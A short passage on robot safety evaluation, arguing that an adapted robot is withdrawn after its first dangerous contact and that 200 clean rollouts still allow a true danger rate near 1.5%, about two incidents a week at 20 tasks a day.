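If the adapted robot does something dangerous, such as pressing hard on a person or throwing an object, the developer should withdraw it after the first occurrence, without waiting for a statistical test. Nguyen and colleagues stopped two of their evaluations for safety, one after a single trial and the other after nine, and counted the remaining trials as failures. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, because 200 rollouts without a dangerous contact are still compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.5%. For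 a robot that does 20 tasks a day, that would be roughly two dangerous contacts a week.
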